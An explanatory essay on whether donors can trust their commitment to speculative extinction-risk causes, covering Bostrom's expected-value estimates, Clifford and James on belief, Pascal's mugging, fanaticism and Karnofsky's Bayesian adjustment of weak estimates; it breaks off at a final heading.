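# Doubt, self-deception and commitment to low-probability extinction risks

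## The worry that one has talked oneself into a far-fetched cause

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Extinction risk is narrower because it excludes collapses that people would survive. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) thought natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes were very unlikely to wipe out humanity within a century, because the species has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. He thought most of the danger came from future technologies, including advanced forms of biotechnology and machine intelligence. He also granted that these are "rather speculative scenarios" and that no rigorous statistical method can determine their probability.

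Some people donate money or devote their careers to reducing low-probability extinction risks. Such a cause is speculative, meaning that its importance rests mainly on argument and estimates, because nobody has observed the harm or will soon be able to measure success.

Suppose a woman has $2,000 to give away this year and will soon choose a career. She could pay for nets that protect children from malaria. Or she could fund, and perhaps later join, a group that tries to prevent extinction caused by a technology nobody has built yet. She has read the arguments for supporting the group and can't find a flaw in them. She also notices that she likes the people who accept them, and that the work would make her life feel important. She can't tell how much of her conviction comes from the arguments. If the risk is imaginary, she will have given up the good that the same money or work would have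 done in its best other use, such as providing nets. Economists call this loss the opportunity cost.

People inside the field have the same trouble. *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement (which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good), describes a respected professional in existential-risk work who felt a disconnect between the arguments they accepted and what seemed important to them. One commenter imagined an outsider's reaction to spending $2,000 on a risk that "might not even be real" when the money could have saved a child. The post offers a partial explanation. Nobody has first-hand experience of extinction, so people come to the subject through explicit argument alone, without anything like the clinic records that can correct a misjudgement about malaria.

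### Bostrom's argument from the size of the future

The case for the speculative option usually rests on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay on decision theory, gives an example. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. B's expected value is ten lives (0.01 × 1,000), so a person who maximises expected value picks B, knowing that it will very probably save nobody.

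The commenter on the forum post applied the same calculation to the $2,000, which would save roughly one life from malaria if spent on bed nets. If giving it to extinction prevention lowered the chance that all eight billion people die this year by one in a billion, it would save eight lives in expectation and be the better choice. If it lowered that chance by only one in ten billion, it would save 0.8 of a life, and the nets would be better. No donor could tell those two probabilities apart, yet on this way of counting the choice depends on which is right.

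Bostrom includes future generations, which the commenter had deliberately left out. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person would have existed anyway. He then supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. At roughly a century per life, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting extinction risk by "one millionth of one percentage point", or 10⁻⁸, therefore saves an expected 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ lives, which is a hundred million.

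This is his most cautious estimate, and it leaves out both space settlement and minds that run on computers. With those included, he arrives at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives that figure only a 1% chance of being correct, and concludes that cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would still be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". That result is too low by a factor of ten billion. One per cent of 10⁵² is 10⁵⁰, and multiplying by 10⁻²⁰ gives 10³⁰ lives, which is 10²¹ times a billion, not 10¹¹ times. The error doesn't weaken Bostrom's conclusion, which is itself a reason for unease. If a result can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without anybody needing to change their mind, it is very little help in detecting a wrong input.

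If the commenter's sum uses the cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ lives instead of the eight billion people now alive, the $2,000 saves ten million lives in expectation. Extinction prevention would still beat the nets even if the guess about the money's effect were a million times too high. Bostrom writes that one "might consequently argue" that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than the certain saving of a billion lives. He is more guarded about his practical rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb for impersonal moral action and says that there are other moral ends.

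For the woman with the $2,000, this makes the worry worse. Doubt about a belief ordinarily weakens the case for acting on it. Here she can decide that her reasons are mostly rationalisation, cut her confidence a thousandfold, and still get the same recommendation. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) treats the choice between public health and existential risk as one that donors really face, and observes that Bostrom's reasoning would hold even if the chance of success were around 10⁻³⁰. Tarsney's intuition is that a person may rationally either take the long shot or prefer a high chance of doing a significant amount of good. It is hard to establish whether decision theory can support that intuition. The best-known example of the problem is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger's baseless claim about vast stakes seems to oblige one to pay.

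### The shipowner and his opposite

*The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the English mathematician William Clifford, describes a shipowner who talks himself into believing that his ship is safe. The ship, which is about to carry emigrants, is old, was not well built, and has often needed repairs. People have suggested to him that it may not be seaworthy. He thinks about having it overhauled, but that would be expensive, and the thought makes him unhappy. So he reminds himself that it has come safely through many voyages and storms, trusts Providence to look after families seeking a better life, and dismisses his suspicions of builders and contractors as ungenerous. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

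Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford argues that the owner would be "not one jot" less guilty if the ship had arrived safely on this voyage and many others, because his guilt depends on how he came by the belief, not on whether it turned out true.

The story is about complacency, and people who work on extinction risk could fairly cite it against their critics. But it can also be reversed. The owner's ship might be sound, but a pamphlet on wrecks troubles him, and he discusses it with other men who have read it. When a surveyor passes the hull, he tells himself that surveyors want to be hired again, and that every lost ship had a good record until it was lost. He keeps the ship in port and spends the fares on pumps, believing that he is the only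 man in the harbour who takes human life seriously. The emigrants remain in the poverty they had hoped to leave.

The alarmed owner has handled the evidence exactly as badly as Clifford's complacent owner did. The complacent owner may learn the truth when his ship sinks, but the alarmed owner never will, because he keeps his ship in port and so never sees it arrive safely. He can count each year without a drowning as a success.

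Clifford also gave an example of false alarm. On an island, a society of agitators accuses the followers of a minority religion of stealing children from their guardians, and tries to ruin respected citizens. A commission finds the accused innocent, on evidence the agitators could easily have obtained. Clifford again varies the ending, so that a later inquiry shows the accused were guilty after all, and again his verdict on the accusers is the same. His objection therefore applies to alarm as well as to optimism, even when the alarm is well meant.

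Both owners engage in self-deception, though philosophers disagree about almost everything in the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal definition, in which some motive or emotion leads a person to acquire and keep a false belief despite evidence against it. This definition is hard for a person in doubt to apply, because she doesn't yet know whether her belief is false. In a wider sense that is more useful to her, self-deception is coming to hold or keep a belief through one's own biased handling of evidence, usually without noticing. This sense covers Clifford's owner whether or not the ship arrives safely. A closely related concept, motivated reasoning, is gathering or judging evidence in a way shaped by what one wants to conclude.

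She might be able to rule out self-deception by looking inward if the older view of it is right. Philosophers used to model self-deception on lying to someone else, which requires an intention to deceive, and she can find no such intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this view with that of the philosopher Alfred Mele, who argues that no intention is needed. On his account, a person deceives herself if a desire skews how she treats the evidence, this produces a false belief, and the evidence she has favours the opposite. Mele later added two conditions: the person is aware of a significant chance that she is wrong, and she reaches her belief by reflective, critical reasoning that she wrongly thinks is sound. These should trouble any thoughtful enthusiast, because they mean that she could reason carefully, admit her doubts and still be deceiving herself.

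Mele also explains why wishes distort some beliefs and not others: people test a hypothesis in a way that avoids whichever mistake they would find worse. The encyclopedia's example is a man who loves a certain chocolate and would rather falsely believe that its farmers are well treated than falsely believe that they are exploited. Clifford's shipowner dreaded the bill for a refit, so he needed a lot of persuading that anything was wrong. Someone who has absorbed Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives most fears missing a real danger, so if Mele is right, she may need very little persuading that one exists. High stakes can be a good reason to act on a small probability, but not to think it larger, and a person who confuses the two makes the same mistake as the man with the pumps.

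### James on the two ways of being duped

Clifford's rule was that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." Applied strictly, it seems to exclude all speculative causes. The American philosopher William James answered in *The Will to Believe* (1897) that the rule merges two aims, knowing the truth and avoiding error, which are "two separable laws". A person who believes nothing avoids every false belief but also misses every true one. James thought that putting the avoidance of error first was a choice, and a fearful one, like that of a general who tells his soldiers to keep out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. He asked what proof there is that being fooled through hope is so much worse than being fooled through fear.

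James was defending religious belief, which hope encourages and fear of error discourages. The feelings don't divide so neatly over extinction risk. Fear and the hope of mattering can both push a person towards the belief, while the wish for an ordinary life can push her away from it. His logical point still applies to a donor who turns down every speculative cause. She avoids funding a false alarm but risks neglecting a real danger.

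This justifies less belief than it may seem to, because James allowed feeling to settle a question only where the evidence cannot, and only where the choice is live (both answers seem possible to the person), momentous and forced. He said that in most scientific questions the choice is not forced and it is wiser to wait. Whether a given technology could end humanity looks like a question of that kind, and she can decline to answer yes or no. But she does have to decide what to do with the $2,000 this year, since keeping it is also a decision. James tended to treat believing and acting as one thing. She can separate them by holding a modest probability and asking what actions it justifies. Even Clifford allowed this, writing that it is often our duty "to act upon probabilities" where the evidence does not yet justify belief. His reason was that acting brings in new evidence. That holds only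 partly here, because research may teach us something about a danger but, as Bostrom points out, we could not learn from an extinction after it happened.

### Three questions in place of one

Someone who asks "Have I talked myself into this?" is asking three questions at once, and they can have different answers: whether the belief is well founded, whether it is still worth acting on if it remains doubtful, and how much to commit.

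The best evidence on whether the belief is well founded would be evidence about the danger itself. Where that is thin, we have to rely partly on evidence about the people who believe in it: experiments on how wishes bias judgement, the records of forecasters (including those who put probabilities on catastrophe from AI), the fate of earlier warnings, and the accounts of people who changed their minds. All of this is indirect. If the shipowner wanted his ship to be sound, his confidence is weak evidence that it was, but his wish is not evidence about the state of the hull. In the same way, a woman who discovers that she enjoys being alarmed has a reason to discount her own conviction and look again, but her discovery doesn't show that the world is safe.

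Whether a doubtful belief is worth acting on depends mostly on decision theory, ethics and facts about what the money can do. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may be empty. If you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, the cave is unsafe in the sense that matters to your choice. One can therefore be right to act against a danger that turns out never to have existed. A donation can also be useless against a real danger, if no one has an idea that would reduce it. The relevant questions are how much weight to give a tiny probability, how far to discount an estimate based on little evidence, whether Bostrom's assumptions about future people hold, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

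Even a firm yes leaves open how much to commit. The commenter with the $2,000 thought uncertainty about the numbers was a reason to send part of the money to malaria. A strict maximiser of expected value would reply that the average already includes the uncertainty, and would give it all to whichever option came out ahead. The choice also depends on how much good each further dollar does, on a person's particular skills, and on how easily she can turn back. James says a chemist may find a hypothesis live enough to spend a year testing it, and if the experiments settle nothing, he has lost a year but come to no vital harm. A woman who tries extinction work for a year is in much the same position, unlike one who gives up her profession for it. The same belief, held with the same doubts, might justify spending the year without justifying giving up the profession.

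## Whether a tiny chance of an enormous gain should decide

Pascal's mugging is a puzzle about whether a person should keep following expected value when the probabilities become very small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, discussed it in 2007, and Bostrom published a version in 2009. Kosonen (2022) retells it in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. A stranger asks you for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if you allow him one chance in a trillion of telling the truth, your expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹² days, or a million happy days. If you decide the chance is a thousand times smaller, he can promise a thousand times more days.

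You might answer that the chance is zero. On the usual Bayesian account of learning, though, a person who gives a claim zero probability can never raise it again, whatever she sees. If the stranger took her to the Seventh Dimension and let her go back as often as she liked, she would still have to call it impossible. So Kosonen thinks that even outlandish claims deserve some tiny probability, and that is all the mugger needs. (Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has a different answer, which is to mark down any estimate that rests on so little evidence.)

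The philosopher Dylan Balfour set a version of Pascal's mugging in a pub. A stranger tells Pascal that a secretive organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable within two years. The stranger says that the brewery behind one of the pub's ales also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint. He adds that Pascal must now spend every waking moment doing whatever seems least likely to cause extinction. People who call extinction prevention a mugging have something like this in mind. If the future is large enough, any far-fetched story about saving it seems to outrank a sure good.

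Philosophers call the view behind these cases fanaticism, though they don't mean it as an insult. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. A fanatic in this sense can turn down a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a million lives, because its expected value is only a thousandth of a life, but she must accept that a large enough prize would make a one-in-a-billion chance worth taking.

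In Wilkinson's main example, $2,000 could either buy bed nets and save one life or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future and might let blissful lives go on for ever. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson's own intuition about whether to choose the research is "Surely not", but he argues that this intuition is wrong.

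### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that everyone faces this puzzle, not only believers in expected value. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket good for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

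| Trades accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 1 followed by 100 zeros | about 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | about 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like a bargain, and a person who accepts them all dies that night.

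Someone who takes every trade is reckless, Beckstead and Thomas's term for almost exactly what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. Someone who stops is timid. Timidity requires that there be a payoff and a probability at which no larger prize, of any size, would make up for a slightly smaller chance. Refusing the devil's particular offer isn't enough, because he could make a larger one, such as a trillion times as many years. The remaining option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before, yet the last is not better than the first. That gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

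A short proof shows that no other option is available. Unless timidity is true, a big enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight cut in its probability. Starting from any sure payoff, a finite number of these trades can bring the probability down to any level above zero. By transitivity, the final long shot is better than the sure payoff, which is recklessness. The argument doesn't use expected value, so a donor can't avoid the conclusion by rejecting expected value.

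### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson uses a similar chain of trades, but he concedes that a reader might find it easier to refuse one of the trades than to accept fanaticism. He gives further arguments to make refusing look worse.

Suppose saving 1,000 lives for certain is better than a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives, however large. If a large enough prize at those odds can still beat saving one life for certain, then multiplying the numbers of lives by 1,000 reverses the ranking, although the two choices have the same structure and each life counts the same. A person could avoid this by saying that no prize at one-in-a-million odds ever beats a sure good, however trivial. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one beats any prize at the higher one. She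 would have to give up a chance of saving an astronomical number of lives for a chance of something barely worth having, because the second chance is higher by an amount nobody could detect.

His other argument concerns events that nobody can now affect. One way to reject fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value, so that good things add less as the world's total approaches that limit. But the total includes the lives of ancient Egyptians, so whether the woman with $2,000 should take a long shot could depend on how well they lived, and she might need to learn about ancient Egypt before deciding.

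She can adopt the rule that adding the same fixed value to every outcome never changes how the options rank. That makes known facts about Egypt irrelevant, but not her uncertainty about them. The safe option adds a modest amount v, so it helps the world reach a given level of total value only if the rest of history falls short of that level by less than v. The risky option, if its prize is large enough, has probability ε of helping even when the rest of history falls far short. If her uncertainty about the rest of history is spread widely enough, shortfalls smaller than v are so unlikely that the risky option has the better chance of reaching any given level.

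Stochastic dominance is the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. It is much weaker than expected value and very hard to reject, and here it requires her to prefer the long shot. Wilkinson then moves the example to the Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation where much remains to be excavated. She must prefer the long shot now, even though she knows that if she spent years finding out what happened there, she would stop preferring it whatever she found.

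The result is ingenious but depends on an extreme kind of uncertainty. Wilkinson's example is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with tails so heavy that it has no average, and he admits that we may know enough about Egypt to rule it out. The argument also assumes that she should rank her options by the value of the whole world, including the past. She could instead consider only the difference she makes, though Beckstead and Thomas point to objections to that too.

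### The case against

Most people who reject fanaticism do so because it seems absurd. Wilkinson answers that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These results are good reasons to distrust a feeling that some risk is too small to matter, but they don't show that the feeling is mistaken for a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, where no amount of experience could correct it.

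A better objection starts from the usual defence of expected value, that following it gives the best results in the long run. The philosopher Bradley Monton replies that we live once, and not for long enough to average out our luck. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for a person's own life. In morality, he says, countless people are making choices, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed. A story of Kosonen's shows the limits of this. Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads brings bliss across the galaxies, and tails brings fifty years of torment for everyone on Earth, after which Satan returns with the same offer. He can return 20 million times before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and the chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). The prize is so large that Pascal accepts every time. Refusing is almost certain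 to work out better over the whole run, so here the appeal to the long run counts against expected value.

Beckstead and Thomas also raise a problem of consistency. In one game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A player who maximises expected value would therefore trade any winnings for a new game. But the new game can't be better than the one she has just played, because it offers the same prizes at the same odds. Beckstead and Thomas construct a gamble of this kind for every reckless theory, including those that don't use expected value.

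A reckless person will also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Our descendants might reach the limits of technology and be nearly sure that infinite value is impossible. They could then build a utopia, but if they are reckless, they will probably spend almost all their resources looking for infinite value instead, while becoming surer every year that they won't find it.

### Ways out, and what they cost

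A ceiling on value defeats the mugger's argument, because beyond some point he has nothing more to offer. But it also leads to bad choices at ordinary odds. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, a fair coin decides whether you get ten billion happy years, which would bring you very close to the ceiling, or an hour of misery. You could instead have 10⁸⁰ happy years if the coin lands heads, but one more second of misery if it lands tails. With the ceiling, the extra second counts for more than the extra years, so you should turn the offer down. Kosonen finds the moral version no easier to accept, since it implies that saving some very large number of people for certain is better than saving any number, however large, with a probability of almost one.

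The ceiling on value can also make an unlikely possibility decisive. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite exclude a conspiracy theory on which the past was horrible. If the theory is false, the world is already near the ceiling and further benefits hardly count. An act that helps a few people only if the theory is true could therefore be better than one that helps everybody alive if it is false.

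The other popular remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, and Kosonen collects several proposals. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, which is how much more likely a 47-year-old man is to die within 24 hours than a 37-year-old, a difference nobody worries about. Monton defends the practice today with a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of fifty tails in a row, and says that each person may choose their own within reason. Buffon's threshold is about 200 billion times Monton's, and most of the probabilities that a donor to extinction prevention cares about lie between the two.

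Thresholds also depend on how one describes what might happen. Extinction by asteroid this century might be likely enough to count, while extinction by asteroid in any particular hour is not, even though the century is made up of such hours. Beckstead and Thomas address this by ranking a choice's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. They reject this version too, which they call tail discounting, because it implies that saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than saving one life with a probability just above it.

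Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* defends a more modest rule, which requires only that you avoid stochastically dominated options. Taken alone, neither paying the mugger nor keeping your money dominates the other, so both are permitted. But we are also uncertain about the rest of the universe. As Wilkinson summarises the argument, the value of distant events roughly follows the number of inhabited planets, and we know so little about that number that dominance often favours the long shot. Tarsney thinks this holds in many cases where the chance is at least one in a billion, and probably for much smaller chances. Below some probability, you are no longer required to take the long shot. This view lets you refuse the mugger while still taking small probabilities seriously, but it makes what a donor owes to people on Earth depend on her uncertainty about life on other planets. Wilkinson objects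 to his opponents' views because they imply much the same dependence.

### One donation and a whole movement

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who argue for prioritizing the long-term future, suggest that spending $1 billion on AI safety could cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. At that rate, $10,000 would cut it by 1 in 10 billion, the figure Kosonen uses. The table gives her figures for $10,000 and scales them up, on the crude assumption that every dollar does equal good.

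| Cause | Cut in extinction risk from $10,000 | From $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 1 in 500 million |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 1 in 330 billion |

A follower of Condorcet who gives $10,000 to AI safety must treat her effect as zero, because her chance of making a difference is below his threshold. A foundation that gives $1 billion clears the threshold. But the billion might consist of 100,000 gifts of $10,000. Each donor would then be right to think that her own gift does nothing, even though the gifts together do something worth doing. Monton's threshold gives the same result for gifts of these sizes to asteroid detection.

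Tarsney's second paper on the subject, *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), turns this into a proof. It considers a person who will always accept a small sure improvement in exchange for a small enough added chance of disaster. If "small enough" means 1 in 1,000, the possible ways the world could be can be divided into 1,000 equally likely cases, each starting at level 1,001. The first trade raises every case by one level except the first, which falls by 1,000. The second trade does the same with the second case as the exception, and each later trade moves on to the next case. The person prefers making each trade to refusing it. But after 1,000 trades, each case has gained 999 levels and lost 1,000, so she has moved from a certain 1,001 to a certain 1,000. That is a sure loss, and it shows that her preferences are circular.

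The same arithmetic applies if a thousand people make one trade each, which is a strong reason not to judge a donation as though nobody else were giving. But if donations are judged as a group, someone has to decide who belongs to the group. A donor could get almost any gift over the threshold, even one that pays for nothing useful, by counting it together with enough other people's donations.

She might try to keep the threshold and apply it strictly to her own influence, by separating the possibilities where catastrophe happens whatever she does, those where it never happens, and the unlikely ones where her gift decides the outcome, then ignoring the last group. Kosonen objects that this division is arbitrary, and that dividing the possibilities by how much is at stake is less arbitrary but leads to plain mistakes. Kosonen's example has two space programmes of equal cost and, for simplicity,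 a threshold just above 2%. Without either programme, humanity lasts a billion years. The first gives a 3% chance of two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion, while the second gives 4% and 1%. The only difference is that in one possible turn of events the second achieves two billion years where the first would have achieved five, so the first is plainly better. But a donor who ignores the chances below the threshold would score the first at about 1.03 billion years and the second at about 1.04 billion.

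### Whether extinction work is a mugging

Many people who worry about AI deny that they resemble the mugger's victim. Yudkowsky disavows Pascalian reasoning, and the blogger Ozy Brennan answers the accusation by saying that 10% is an ordinary probability. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the same figure in 2020 for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years, and put the total from all causes at one in six. Kosonen takes a deliberately cautious figure for AI from Greaves and MacAskill, one in a thousand, and even that is above the thresholds that Buffon, Condorcet and Monton chose. If estimates like these are roughly right, it is a mistake to call the danger itself Pascalian.

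Estimates of the risk don't settle whether a donor should give, because the chance that a danger is real is different from the chance that her money averts it. The risk of catastrophe could be 10% while the chance that $10,000 would prevent it is 1 in 10 billion. Similarly, Pascal in the pub could think a deadly pandemic fairly likely and still doubt that a pint of ale would determine whether it happens.

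Greaves and MacAskill compare acting on small chances like these with wearing a seat belt. A belt is very unlikely to save your life on any one journey, yet nobody thinks you a fanatic for wearing it. The comparison shows that acting on a small probability isn't absurd in itself. But millions of people wear seat belts on separate journeys, so it is practically certain that belts save some of them, and we can count the survivors. Gifts to prevent extinction all aim to prevent the same event. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, the chance that the whole billion changes nothing is 99,999 in 100,000, and we could never tell from statistics whether it made a difference.

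Tarsney thinks that "a tiny chance of an enormous gain" misdescribes the choice. The risk of extinction is middling whether or not a donor gives, and her donation can change it slightly. He compares this with voting, where your candidate already has a fair chance and your vote raises it a little. In his view, we should care about how things turn out, not about whether we made the difference. If so, the change in probability is tiny, but the probability itself is not.

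He doesn't offer this as reassurance. Suppose you can choose between one unit of value for certain and a 0.2% chance of 1,000 units. Now suppose you already have a 49.9% chance of 1,000 units, and can either add one unit whatever happens or raise that chance to 50.1%. He thinks people who find the first gamble fanatical will feel the same about the second. The two cases differ in whether the standard remedies work. Tail discounting removes the mugger's prize because it lies at the far end of what might happen. It doesn't discount extinction, because both better and worse futures are reasonably likely, so a cut in the risk from 50% to just under 50% counts in full. A ceiling on value can even favour extinction work. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, saving one more life will probably improve a world already near the ceiling, where it hardly counts. Someone who refuses the mugger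 on principle may therefore still have to take extinction prevention seriously.

The payoff needn't be astronomical either. Kosonen assumes that $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, saves 2.5 lives. For a 1-in-10-billion cut in extinction risk to do better, the future must hold more than 25 billion people in expectation, far fewer than Bostrom's 10⁵² lives. With a steady population of 11 billion, humanity would need to last an expected 265 years or so to reach that number.

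Decision theory still doesn't require the woman to choose the long shot. Tarsney's proof counts against a rule that always favours the sure improvement, but he says the case for requiring the long shot needs more doubtful premises, such as the assumption that a rational person can rank every pair of options. He prefers a middle position on which she may have no settled preference between some sure goods and some long shots. She can then choose the nets repeatedly, as long as her choices don't add up to a guaranteed loss. The drawback is that her principles will sometimes not determine what she should do.

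The comparison depends heavily on the figure of 1 in 10 billion. We can work out the odds of a lottery ticket by counting the tickets, but we have no such count for the effect of a gift to AI safety. If the true figure were 1 in 10 trillion, the future would have to hold more than 25 trillion people for the gift to do more good than the nets.

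## Why large estimates built on thin evidence should be reduced

The figure of 1 in 10 billion for a $10,000 gift is an informed guess, as are most estimates of how much a donation reduces the risk of extinction. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky argued that donors shouldn't act on such estimates without adjusting them, even if the people who make them guess too low as often as too high. In GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, he compares a new restaurant, whose three online reviews average five stars, with an older one, whose 200 reviews average 4.75. He thinks the older one should clearly rank higher.

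BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, handles this problem by giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. If we score the restaurants the same way, the new one falls from 5 to 3.97, and the older one only from 4.75 to 4.70.

Karnofsky thinks many donors multiply several rough guesses together and rank charities by the result, without reducing the estimates that rest on little evidence. In one of his examples, you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you wildly guess that giving the $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If you compare only the estimates, you should walk past the child. Donors who decide this way also have little reason to check their guesses. Karnofsky imagines people who think that trying to control the weather is the most valuable thing they could do. They have little reason to pay someone to find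 out whether they can control it, because that would take money from the project that looks best.

### How the adjustment works

Karnofsky's remedy is Bayesian adjustment, which moves an estimate towards your prior, which is what you expected beforehand. The less reliable the estimate is, the further it moves. Suppose experience suggests that the value of gifts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which means that about two-thirds of gifts have a value between -1 and 1.

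Someone then estimates that a particular gift is worth 10. If the errors in such estimates also follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. For this prior, that equals 10 ÷ (s² + 1), where s is the standard deviation of the estimate's error.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value of an estimate of 10 |
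|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | about 0.1 |

You can take a precise estimate almost literally, but an estimate whose error is as large as the estimate itself should be reduced to about a hundredth of its original value.

Karnofsky applies this to Pascal's mugging. The mugger claims that paying him is worth X, but the claim is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, so its error has a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is (X ÷ X²) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ X²), which equals X ÷ (X² + 1). That is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.001 when X is 1,000. Beyond X = 1, the adjusted value falls as the mugger promises more. If a donor instead only allows for a 99.99% chance that the mugger is lying, she values the offer at 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X increases. Karnofsky thinks her discount looks cautious but is far too small.

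The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error stayed at 3, the adjusted value would be X ÷ 10, and the mugger could again win by promising more. The other is that the prior is a bell curve, which makes extreme values so rare that it nearly rules out the mugger's claim before he makes it. A value ten standard deviations above the average is about 10²² times less likely than the average itself.

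### The same sum in powers of ten

Some charities may do ten or a hundred times as much good as others, and a bell curve in ordinary units describes such differences badly. Karnofsky says his argument also works if the bell curve applies to orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. On this scale, a typical gift is 0, one ten times as good is 1, and one a hundred times as good is 2. With a prior whose standard deviation is 1, about two-thirds of gifts lie between a tenth of the typical value and ten times it.

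Suppose someone claims that a gift is ten billion times as good as a typical one, or ten orders of magnitude better, and the error has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The rule gives 10 ÷ (9 + 1), or one order of magnitude. The median estimate is therefore that the gift is ten times as good as a typical one, with the true value equally likely to be higher or lower. This cuts the claim by a factor of a billion, but the gift still looks unusually good.

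A person who maximises expected value needs the mean, though, which is higher than the median here because a few enormous possibilities pull it up. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a 2013 reply to Karnofsky, makes this point. In the example, the mean is about 109 times the value of a typical gift. The spread of the prior matters even more. Doubling it to two orders of magnitude raises the median from 10 to about 1,200 and the mean to about 1.8 million. Nobody knows the spread of charitable value well enough to choose between one order of magnitude and two.

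The same rule applies to the choice between extinction prevention and nets. With Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting extinction risk by 1 in 10 billion saves a million lives in expectation. Kosonen's figure for the same $10,000 spent on nets is 2.5 lives, so extinction prevention looks 400,000 times as good (5.6 orders of magnitude). If a typical speculative gift does as much good as the nets, and the spreads are one and three orders of magnitude as before, the median estimate for extinction prevention falls to about 3.6 times the value of the nets and the mean to about 40 times. If a typical speculative gift does only a hundredth as much good as the nets, the median falls to about 0.06 times their value and the mean to about 0.6 times, which makes the nets the better choice.

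The choice therefore depends on where the donor centres her prior, which the formula doesn't determine. BeerAdvocate knows the average score of its beers, but a donor has to decide whether to compare a charity with others of its kind, with all charities, or with everything people do for others, and she has no average for any of these groups. Even BeerAdvocate gives no reason for using ten extra reviews. Karnofsky believes it once used more, and that obscure beers overtook famous ones when it lowered the number.

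He concludes that intuition often makes this adjustment better than a formula, because it draws on more experience than anyone can write down. He also concedes that people can use intuition as cover for believing whatever suits them. This is a serious drawback for someone who suspects that she has talked herself into a cause, because she could make the adjustment as mild or as severe as she liked and still feel rigorous.

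### The reply on behalf of extinction work

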